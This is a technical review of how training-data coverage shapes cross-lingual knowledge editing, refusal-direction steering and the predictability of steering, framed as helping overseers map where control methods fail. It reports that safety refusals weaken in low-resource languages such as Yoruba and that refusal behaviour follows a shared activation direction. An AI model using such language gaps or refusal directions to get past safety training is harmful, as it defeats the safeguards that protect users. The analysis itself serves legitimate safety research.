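Llama 2's training text was 89.70% English. Another 8.38% was in no identified language, and part of that was computer code. The next largest shares were German (0.17%), French (0.16%) and Swedish (0.15%), followed by Chinese, Spanish and Russian at 0.13% each (*Blessing of Multilinguality*, 2025). Czech had 0.03% (*MEXA*, 2024). Arabic and Hebrew fell below the 0.005% needed to appear in Meta's list (*Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners*, 2024).

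Even a tiny share of the training data can be a lot of text. Llama 2's training data contained about 2 trillion tokens, including about 600 million tokens of Czech if the shares apply to tokens.

Some open models are trained on a more even mix of languages. BLOOM's training text was 30% English, 16% simplified Chinese and 13% French, according to *A Survey on Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024). *Apertus* (2025) reports training on text in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of it in languages other than English. Most developers publish no breakdown, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the shares by having a model generate 100,000 random texts and counting the languages. For Llama 2, this gave roughly the same ranking as the published figures (a rank correlation of about 0.8).

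### Editing in English and asking in another language

In *Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025), Wu, Ding and colleagues used English to edit facts in Llama 2, then asked about them in eleven other languages. Their score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the intended one, so even an unedited model can score well above zero. In *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025), an unedited Llama 3 scored about 31% on a similar test.

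Wu and colleagues give no score for the unedited model. The best substitute in their results is a restricted form of fine-tuning that mostly failed, scoring only 53% even in English. The table uses it as a rough baseline for the nine languages with a known share:

| Language | Share of training text | ROME | Weak fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.17% | 60.8% | 39.8% | 21 points |
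| French | 0.16% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 17 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 57.4% | 39.5% | 18 |
| Russian | 0.13% | 41.7% | 39.8% | 2 |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 49.9% | 51.8% | −2 |
| Dutch | 0.12% | 58.9% | 39.0% | 20 |
| Portuguese | 0.09% | 54.9% | 39.3% | 16 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 56.9% | 46.2% | 11 |
| Czech | 0.03% | 56.5% | 41.8% | 15 |

ROME's scores barely correlate with each language's share of the training text (rank correlation 0.10). Czech scored much higher than Russian, despite having less than a quarter as much text. Russian and Chinese, the two languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, show almost no effect beyond the rough baseline.

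Among the seven languages that use the same alphabet as English, however, the differences closely follow each language's share of the training text (rank correlation 0.82). More text may therefore help once the alphabet is the same. But German and Dutch are also the closest relatives of English in the table, and seven languages are too few to separate the effect of more text from that of similarity to English.

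Other methods carried over better. A method that states the new fact in the prompt, with a few worked examples, scored 68% in Russian and 54% in Thai, where ROME scored only 35%. The model could therefore often express the new facts in these languages, so poor Russian or Thai doesn't fully explain ROME's low scores. Wu and colleagues then trained the model further on parallel texts so that it would apply an English statement to questions in another language. This raised the scores to about 89% in Russian and 90% in Thai, slightly above German at 87%, though the extra training may count as better coverage of these languages.

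The success of edits made directly in Chinese also depends on the method. ROME scored 72% when Wu and colleagues made and tested the edits in Chinese, compared with 96% when they did both in English. A less restricted form of fine-tuning scored 100% in both languages.

### Alphabet and amount of data

In *BABELEDITS*, Green, Gaschi and colleagues (2025) made 1,042 edits to Llama 3.1 in English, one after another, and tested them in ten other languages. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

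The table shows two of their methods. One is ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. The other is their own method, BabelReFT, which leaves the weights alone and applies a learned change to the activations wherever the subject's name appears, using a list of its translations. The data rating runs from 0 to 5 and describes how much data exists for a language in general, since Meta has not published detailed shares for this model:

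| Language | Latin alphabet | Data rating | Fine-tuning | BabelReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 5 | 63.8% | 98.5% |
| Italian | Yes | 4 | 33.8% | 64.4% |
| German | Yes | 5 | 30.5% | 63.0% |
| French | Yes | 5 | 25.9% | 49.9% |
| Croatian | Yes | 4 | 19.9% | 40.9% |
| Quechua | Yes | 1 | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Arabic | No | 5 | 7.8% | 20.9% |
| Japanese | No | 5 | 8.4% | 19.4% |
| Georgian | No | 3 | 4.8% | 18.4% |
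| Chinese | No | 5 | 11.4% | 13.2% |
| Burmese | No | 1 | 0.3% | 2.2% |

The BabelReFT column is the better guide, because so many rounds of fine-tuning badly damaged the model's other abilities. Croatian did about twice as well as Arabic or Japanese, although each of those has about twice as many Wikipedia articles. But the amount of data also matters, as Quechua and Burmese have the least and did worst in their groups. Above that level, more data made little difference among the languages with non-Latin scripts, where Georgian came close to Japanese and beat Chinese.

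The alphabet also affects edits that start from other languages. Green and colleagues made single edits by fine-tuning in each language and averaged the results over all eleven languages. Edits in Quechua scored 24%, about the same as edits in Arabic, Japanese or Chinese (25 to 26%), while edits in Croatian scored 35%.

Related languages often share an alphabet, so some of this could come from similarity between the languages. *MLaKE* (2025) found that edits carry over better within a language family than between families. Vietnamese and Russian help separate the effect of alphabet from that of relatedness, because Vietnamese is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, while Russian is distantly related but uses Cyrillic. In Wu and colleagues' results, Vietnamese gained 11 points over the rough baseline and Russian gained 2. *BMIKE-53* (2025), which tested 53 languages by stating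 the new fact in the prompt, also found that script strongly affects success. One reason it gives is that models sometimes answer in the wrong language.

### Why an English edit can miss the same question in Hindi

ROME attaches a new fact to the key that the subject's name produces inside one layer. "Richard Feynman" is spelled the same in English and Italian, so the keys are probably similar. The Hindi spelling shares no tokens with the English one, so an edit made in English carries over only if the model has learned to give both spellings similar keys.

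Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, calculated how much of an English edit reaches another language:

```
α  =  (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₂) / (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁)
```

Here k₁ is the English key, k₂ is the key for the same subject in the other language, and C is the matrix from ROME's formula. If α is 1, the whole change carries over to the other language. In the edited layer of Llama 3.1, α averaged 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu.

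The change also has to point in a useful direction. Suppose the English edit moves the layer's output by (1, 0) on English text but by only about (0.03, 0) on Hindi text. On the same scale, an edit made directly in Hindi would move the output by about (0.23, 0.90). Even at full strength, the English edit would miss most of the change needed in Hindi, because that change is mainly in the second coordinate.

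To test whether better-matched keys would help, Verma and colleagues trained the model further so that names in different languages produced similar activations. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one:

| Language | α before | α after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
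| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 33.6% | 39.5% |

After the extra training, much more of each edit carried over to the other languages, but success rose clearly only in Urdu and Chinese, and it fell in German. The training also lowered accuracy on a test of language understanding by 4 to 8 points. Similar keys are therefore not enough to make an edit work in another language. BabelReFT's results support this, since it finds the subject's name in every language by lookup but scored only 13% in Chinese.

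The difference in direction may not explain the rest. The method finds each direct edit by a numerical search, which could arrive at different edits that have the same effect. The size of the mismatch was only weakly related to how much worse English edits did than direct ones (rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.22). Neither the amount of data nor α explains why Chinese did worse than Urdu, which has far less data and received less of the edit.

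### A direction for refusal that many languages share

Steering carries over between languages much better, at least for refusing harmful requests. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used harmful and harmless requests to build a separate mean-difference vector for refusal in each of several languages, and found that these vectors were roughly parallel.

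Adding a refusal direction derived from English to Gemma 2 made the model refuse every harmful request in most of the 14 languages tested. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well. In Yoruba, which has much less training data, the English direction raised refusals from 42% to 72%. It had this large effect even though it was built without any Yoruba examples, whereas a simple coverage account would predict that steering in each language depends on what the model learned in that language during training.

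Yoruba was the only one of the 14 languages with very little data, so Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the test with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in a Qwen model. Belarusian has a data rating of 3, and the other two have a rating of 1. Adding the English direction gave these results:

| Language | Refusals before | Refusals after | Gain | Share of what is possible | Shift in log-odds |
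|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 76% | 99% | 23 points | 96% | 3.4 |
| Bashkir | 12% | 59% | 47 points | 53% | 2.4 |
| Tajik | 8% | 57% | 49 points | 53% | 2.7 |

Measured in log-odds, which account for the different baselines, the vector had a somewhat weaker effect in Bashkir and Tajik. The raw gain is largest in the languages with the least data only because refusals started so low there. The weaker effect supports the coverage hypothesis, although a single model and three languages can't show how general the difference is. Belarusian may also benefit from its similarity to Russian, which has much more text.

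Directions built in the languages with the least data worked less well. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on refusals in English, and the Tajik direction had none in Tajik. But the Tajik direction produced about 63% of the possible change in Belarusian and 30% in English, so Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction works reliably in any language seems too strong for Tajik. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction matched the English one best in layers later than the one used for the test, so the choice of layer may explain some of the failure.

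Results for other kinds of steering are more mixed. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) steered four models towards figurative language in six languages. Vectors built and used in the same language beat random vectors in all 24 combinations of model and language. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared vectors from one language with vectors pooled across several. Pooling helped Gemma 3 in Hausa and Sundanese. It lowered Qwen 3's success by more than 5%, even though Qwen's vectors for different languages were well aligned, so alignment doesn't guarantee that steering will carry over.

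### How well safety training holds across languages

A model can have a shared refusal direction and still fail to use it when a harmful request arrives. Wang and colleagues also tested three unsteered models on the same 572 harmful requests, machine-translated into each language. The models refused this share of them:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 90% | 100% |
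| Dutch | 97% | 84% | 98% |
| Russian | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| Thai | 90% | 79% | 96% |
| Chinese | 88% | 85% | 97% |
| Korean | 71% | 77% | 92% |
| Yoruba | 17% | 26% | 43% |

According to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), Meta tuned Llama 3 for safety in English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. In the Llama column, the model refused more consistently in Dutch and Russian, which are not on this list, than in Thai, which is. Safety training can therefore carry over to a language it did not target, though it carried over less well to Korean and hardly at all to Yoruba.

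Governments have begun to run such comparisons too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports a joint test of models by institutes and offices from nine members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The test covered ten languages, from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili, and five categories of harm, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, mentions the test in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) and warns that safety training can weaken outside English, particularly in languages with less data and in prompts that mix languages.

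Wang and colleagues think the weak point is recognising that a request is harmful. Inside the models, harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate groups in English but overlapped more in other languages. Ivanova found a similar pattern in Qwen, with the clearest separation in English, less in Belarusian, and very little in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. But the measure is imperfect. In Llama 3.1, the measured separation was better in Yoruba than in German, although the model refused far less often in Yoruba.

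If recognition is the weak point, this would help explain why steering carries over better than weight edits. A steering vector changes the activations on every prompt, whether or not the model has recognised anything, but a weight edit takes effect only when the prompt produces the right key. The tasks also differ, since refusing is a general behaviour the model already has, while an edit must produce one particular new answer. A fairer comparison would use both methods to change the same behaviour.

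### Borrowed coverage

Edits and steering can carry over to a language with little training data if the model represents the relevant concept the same way as in a language with plenty. The model then only needs enough text to learn how words in that language connect to the concept. For example, a few sentences about Paris might be enough to link the city's name in that language to what the model already knows from English and French. This is harder when the name is spelled differently, and may be impossible when there is too little text.

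*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models often represent a text's meaning separately from its language, particularly for languages they have trained on extensively. If so, a model needs some training data in a language before that language can benefit from the training data in others.

This fits most of the results better than a simple link between a language's share of the training data and how easily the model can be controlled in it. Burmese, Quechua, Tajik, Bashkir and Yoruba all did badly in at least some tests, as the coverage hypothesis predicts. Among languages with more data, share predicts the results much less well. Edits made in English worked better in Czech than in Russian, and better in Croatian than in Chinese. The refusal direction worked in languages with very different amounts of data. The coverage hypothesis is therefore more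 plausible if coverage includes all the text that trains the shared features, whatever its language.

But this version is also harder to disprove, because almost any result could count as evidence that two languages do or do not share features. Researchers would have to measure the overlap before testing the edit, but the values of α in Verma and colleagues' study did not predict success well.

Serbian would allow a more direct test, since people write it in both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. Researchers could edit a fact in English and ask about it in Serbian in each alphabet. The language and its similarity to English would be the same, so a large difference between the alphabets would point to the spelling of names or to how much text the model had seen in each one. Researchers could separate these two causes by training small models on the same Serbian text with different proportions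 converted to the Latin alphabet.

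## How to find out in advance where a control method will work

Differences in alphabet, baseline or choice of layer can easily be mistaken for an effect of training data. An overseer who wants to know where a control method will fail therefore has to test it systematically on different kinds of input. That takes many runs, so researchers have also looked for measurements that take less work and predict the result.

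### Mapping controllability

The first step is to choose regions that differ in coverage but are otherwise as similar as possible, because other differences between tasks can hide a real effect or create a false one. For example, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested whether a simple measure of a model's activations predicted how well steering worked for different concepts. When the concepts varied in prompt format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, similar numbers of examples and consistent prompts, it was 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model.

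The next step is to measure the baseline on every input, so that researchers don't credit the method with behaviour the policy would have shown anyway. Counting responses is a poor way to measure low baselines. With ten responses per prompt, prompts with true baselines of 1% and 5% will usually both show zero. Where the behaviour is a single token, researchers can read its probability directly from the model.

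Then the overseer applies the method at several strengths, and preferably at several layers. An overseer who tests only one setting could mistake a bad setting for a region that cannot be controlled. In Fan and colleagues' tests, success rose and then fell as the strength increased, and the best range differed greatly between concepts. On two of their three models, vectors from a trained classifier needed about 20 times the strength of mean-difference vectors. Success can also depend on the layer. When Billa steered a small Gemma model from London towards Paris, the edit did nothing at the middle layer, but at layer 22 of 26 the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with a reference to Paris.

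At each setting, the overseer should record damage as well as success, since a broken response can still contain the target behaviour. It helps to keep the two scores separate. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) averages a concept score and a coherence score, both out of 100, so an ordinary response that ignores the concept and gibberish full of it can both score 50. Damage can also appear on inputs where nobody wanted a change, as with the disguised requests in Goyal and Daumé's study, so the test should include such inputs. Billa used 50 unrelated prompts for this.

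The last step is to compare the result with the best possible result, so that the overseer doesn't mistake a limit of the method for poor coverage. Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, compared steering with asking for the behaviour in the prompt. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting a Llama model scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain the low steering score, because the model could evidently imitate these people when prompted.

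A second upper limit is the result the same method achieves with the best strength for each input. If one fixed strength does much worse than this, the problem is the settings. If even the best strengths do much worse than prompting, the method is probably unsuitable for that region.

### How a coverage effect can disappear

Suppose a steering vector raises the log-odds of a formal reply by 2 on every prompt. Researchers test it on 100 prompts about a topic that was common in training and 100 about a rare one. The unmodified model replies formally either 50% of the time or 1% of the time, depending on the prompt:

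| Baseline | Prompts, common topic | Prompts, rare topic | Gain, common topic | Gain, rare topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 20 | 38 points | 38 points |
| 1% | 20 | 80 | 6 points | 6 points |
| All prompts | 100 | 100 | 32 points | 12 points |

Among prompts with the same baseline, steering produces the same gain on both topics. The overall gain is more than twice as large on the common topic only because that topic has more prompts on which the model was already undecided. If coverage had an effect of its own, the gains within a row would differ.

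To compare a control method across two regions, researchers have to match individual prompts by baseline or compare shifts in log-odds, because regions with the same average baseline can still show different gains. Suppose every prompt in one region has a baseline of 50%, while in another region half the prompts have a baseline of 1% and half have 99%. Both regions average 50%, but the same vector raises the average by 38 points in the first and about 3 in the second.

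Researchers can also misjudge why a gain is low. Billa's vector for gender raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012 from a baseline of about 0.4, which Billa says left little room for improvement. Something else probably limited the vector, because a probability of 0.4 can still rise by 0.6, and a constant shift in log-odds has nearly its largest effect on probability at that baseline.

### Predicting success from the first few tokens

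A full map of this kind takes many model runs. Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts, two kinds of vector and up to 45 strengths. A language model labeled each response as understeered (it answers the prompt but lacks the concept), successful (it answers the prompt and shows the concept) or oversteered (it no longer answers the prompt coherently). Human annotators mostly agreed with these labels on a sample of 600 responses.

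The success rates of about 11 to 23% mentioned earlier are averages over all concepts. The rates were lowest for surface features such as capital letters or exactly three bullet points, at 7 to 15%, compared with 13 to 30% for features of tone and argument such as sarcasm or explicit warnings. Bullet points are common in training text, so rarity is unlikely to explain their low rates. A constant push can make bullet points more likely, but it stays the same however many the response already has.

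Fan and colleagues predict the class without generating the whole response. They steer the model for its first few tokens, feed the same tokens through the unsteered model, and compare the two sets of activations at tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6 in several layers. Among other things, they measure how far the activations have moved and whether they have moved in the direction of the vector. A set of decision trees then predicts the class from these measurements and the strength and length of the vector.

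They score the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predictions of a class that are correct with the share of that class's cases that are found. For mean-difference vectors, the average F1 over the three classes was about 0.8 on new prompts with known concepts and about 0.7 on 30 new concepts. Results for classifier-based vectors were harder to predict. In the trees, the first two tokens accounted for over 75% of the importance of the token-based measurements.

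Part of the score on known concepts may come from recognising the concept. Each concept's mean-difference vector has its own length, so the trees can use the length to identify the concept and learn which strengths suit it. A version that used only the strength and this length scored 0.68 to 0.78 on known concepts, but only 0.52 to 0.64 on new ones.

The predictor is useful for choosing a strength. By trying up to 20 promising strengths for each prompt, it achieved about 98% of the success of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. It is less suitable for finding regions where steering will fail, because it needs a steered run first and its score combines whether the strength is right with whether the prompt can be steered at all. It correctly classified 87 to 93% of the oversteered responses but misclassified 20 to 37% of the successful ones as understeered. A better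 test for finding these regions would be whether it can predict which prompts fail at every strength.

### Predicting success before steering

Some methods can predict whether steering will work without first steering the model. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, uses only the weights of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers can steer the model by adding one of these directions to its activations.

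Khan and colleagues tested features that were more active on harmful requests than on neutral text. For each feature, they looked for the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared this strength with how crowded the feature was, measured by the average cosine similarity between its direction and the 50 nearest ones. More crowded features tended to need less strength. The strongest correlation was −0.55, in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Predictions from the weights picked the easier feature out of a pair of one easy and one hard feature 61 to 82% of the time, depending on the model and layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

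One likely reason is that pushing along a feature's direction also pushes along neighbouring directions. The neighbours of easy features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the model's overall refusal direction as those of hard features. If this explanation is right, features with many close neighbours may also cause more side effects, which Khan and colleagues did not measure.

The link disappeared near the end of a smaller Gemma model and reversed in a Qwen model, because crowded features there were more likely never to reach the threshold. Refusal was the only behaviour tested, and the keyword check used to count refusals missed 42.5% of those that an independent judge found.

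Robertson and colleagues predict where to steer and how difficult it will be. They studied rank-one steering, which adds a single vector at one layer, for 20 concepts in three models. For each concept, they computed 500 activation differences from 5 pairs of instructions and 100 questions. They then measured how closely the directions of these differences agreed at each layer, much as Braun and colleagues did at a fixed layer. When they searched only the 15 layers with the best agreement, they needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to get within 5% of the best score found. Restricting the search noticeably worsened the result in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept.

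They also define a concept's granularity:

```
granularity  =  average similarity of differences from the same question
                / average similarity of all differences
```

If these similarities are 0.6 and 0.5, the granularity is 1.2. A high value means that the direction changes from question to question, like the directions for money and health prompts in the earlier example. Concepts with higher granularity tended to take more trials to steer well (a correlation of 0.44) and to have lower best scores (−0.46). These correlations are moderate, but anyone can compute granularity before steering. Robertson and colleagues conclude that a single vector can often work and that the main difficulty is finding the right settings. However, even after a long search, steering did worse than prompting on concepts with high granularity.

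Billa's measure uses the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to an earlier layer's activations to get a score for each token. Billa counts how often this gives the right answer at each layer and takes the highest rate. This rate correlates with the effect of steering at 0.86 to 0.91, partly because some concepts score zero on both. Without the lowest-scoring concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 in two smaller models and at least 0.84 in three others. The rate in a small Gemma model also predicted the effect of steering in larger Qwen and Llama models, so a small model might be enough for a first check.

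None of these four predictors uses training coverage as an input, though coverage may affect some of them indirectly. For example, when the small Gemma model answered a prompt wrongly, the logit lens was rarely right either, so Billa's measure partly reflects what the model knows. To find out whether coverage improves the prediction, researchers could repeat Billa's test on an OLMo model, whose training text is public, and include document counts. If coverage affects control only by building features, the counts should add little to a prediction that already uses the measure of activations.

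### Estimating coverage

For a game-playing agent, the obvious estimate is how often it visited each state. But hardly any two mazes look the same, so almost every exact picture has a count of zero or one. Researchers have to group the pictures, and the counts depend on whether they group them by the position of the agent or of the cheese. The counts also depend on which version of the agent they run. A finished agent goes fairly directly to its goal and may never enter dead ends that it explored thousands of times early in training, so running versions saved throughout training would give a better estimate.

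For a language model, researchers can count terms in the training text if the developer has published it. A search for "Jordan" counts the country, the river and the basketball player, while a search for "Michael Jordan" misses sentences that refer to him only as "he". Copies of one page raise the count without adding variety. Many behaviours that people want to steer, such as short-sightedness, have no term to count.

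Small samples also cause problems, as another test by Khan and colleagues shows. They measured how strongly each feature's activity correlated with that of other features on 99 prompts. In one model, this score seemed to predict the strength needed for steering (a correlation of 0.33). But 59 of the 75 features were never active on those prompts and so scored zero. Among the other 16, there was no significant link. Counts from a small sample of training text could mislead in the same way, because most rare terms would not appear in it.

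Researchers can infer a term's frequency from the model's own representations without needing the training text, but this makes the test circular. If they call a fact "common" because the model represents it clearly, they can't use that label to show that common facts are easier to edit.

The third estimate measures how close an input's activations are to those that occurred in training. One such measure is kᵀC⁻¹k from the editing formulas, with C computed from a sample of text. A higher score means more unusual activations. In the earlier example, where C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, the activations (10, 0) score 1 and the equally long (0, 10) score 100. This measure needs no labels or word lists, but a layer may ignore whatever makes an input unusual. The measure can also miss differences that affect later layers. In the maze network, it would rate the activity around the cheese as equally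 familiar in the bottom left and the top right, although later layers treat the two differently.

Whether the steered activations look normal is also a poor way to judge an edit. Shih and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer with those from a run that performed the target task, which are normal for the model. This had less than 2% of the effect of replacing them in all the remaining layers. The steering vectors that achieved 54% and 82% of the larger effect were, respectively, 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change between the two tasks.

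### Comparing fifteen maze networks

Langosco and colleagues' fifteen maze networks avoid many of these problems because the researchers chose the coverage by varying n, the side length of the top-right block where the cheese appeared. Mini and colleagues published retargeting maps for the network with n = 5, but for the others they report only how the unmodified agents behaved.

To compare all fifteen networks, researchers would need to find the cheese-tracking channels in each, since channel 55 may do something different in another. They would then use a separate set of mazes to choose several intervention strengths, and try to send each agent to the same squares in the same full-size mazes. This keeps the layout and the distance from the start constant, unlike comparing squares within one network.

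The ninth square from the right in the top row is a good target. It was inside the training block for n = 9 to 15 and outside it for n = 1 to 8. Smaller training mazes are in the middle of the picture and don't extend to the top row, so it doesn't matter here whether coverage is defined by position in the maze or in the picture.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Retargeting map of one network | Control over the top-row target as n grows |
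|---|---|---|
| Coverage as frequency | Best inside the training block, with a drop at its edge | Low until n = 8, higher at n = 9, then gradually lower |
| Coverage as signal | Best past junctions where the paths to cheese and corner often separated in training | Rises as more training mazes separate the paths at the junctions on its route |
| Coverage as variety | Extends well beyond the training block | Rises gradually, starting before n = 9 |
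| Baseline | The same shift in log-odds everywhere | Changes only as much as the baseline predicts |
| Tuning | Best near the targets used to choose the strength | No consistent change if the tuning targets stay the same |
| Entrenchment | Worst where the agent has to leave its usual route | Rises gradually as the habit of going to the corner weakens |

The frequency explanation predicts a decline after n = 9, because the block grows from 81 squares to 225 and the cheese therefore appears on any one square about 64% less often. The variety explanation predicts the opposite, so these networks are unusually good for telling the two explanations apart.

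The variety and entrenchment explanations both predict a gradual rise. Researchers could distinguish them by weakening the pull towards the corner, as setting channel 121 to zero seems to do in the n = 5 network. If the networks with small training blocks then become as easy to redirect as the others, they were already able to go elsewhere and entrenchment was preventing it.

Because the unmodified agents also differ, researchers should record the probability of each correct turn before and after the edit and compare the shifts in log-odds. They should measure each turn separately because a score for the whole path may not show a missed turn.

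They also need to test real cheese on each target. Langosco and colleagues found that agents got better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze as the training block grew, and an edit that imitates cheese will probably improve for the same reason. If the ratio of the edit's effect to real cheese's effect stays constant, coverage has changed how the agent responds to cheese without making the edit a better substitute for it. This ratio is not informative for n = 1 and n = 2, because those agents did not pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five block, so real cheese there would have almost no effect.

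These two networks already provide a little evidence. In training for n = 1 to 5, cheese never appeared outside that block, yet the agents with n = 3 to 5 sometimes went to cheese there. How often cheese appeared at those positions in training can't explain the difference, but greater variety inside the block might.

With only one network of each size, a jump at n = 9 could be a quirk of that network. Even the n = 5 and n = 6 networks responded differently to adding the cheese vector. Other targets in the top row provide a partial check, because control over the fifth square from the right should jump at n = 5 and control over the thirteenth at n = 13. Training several networks of each size would be a stronger check, and it is practical because the networks are small.
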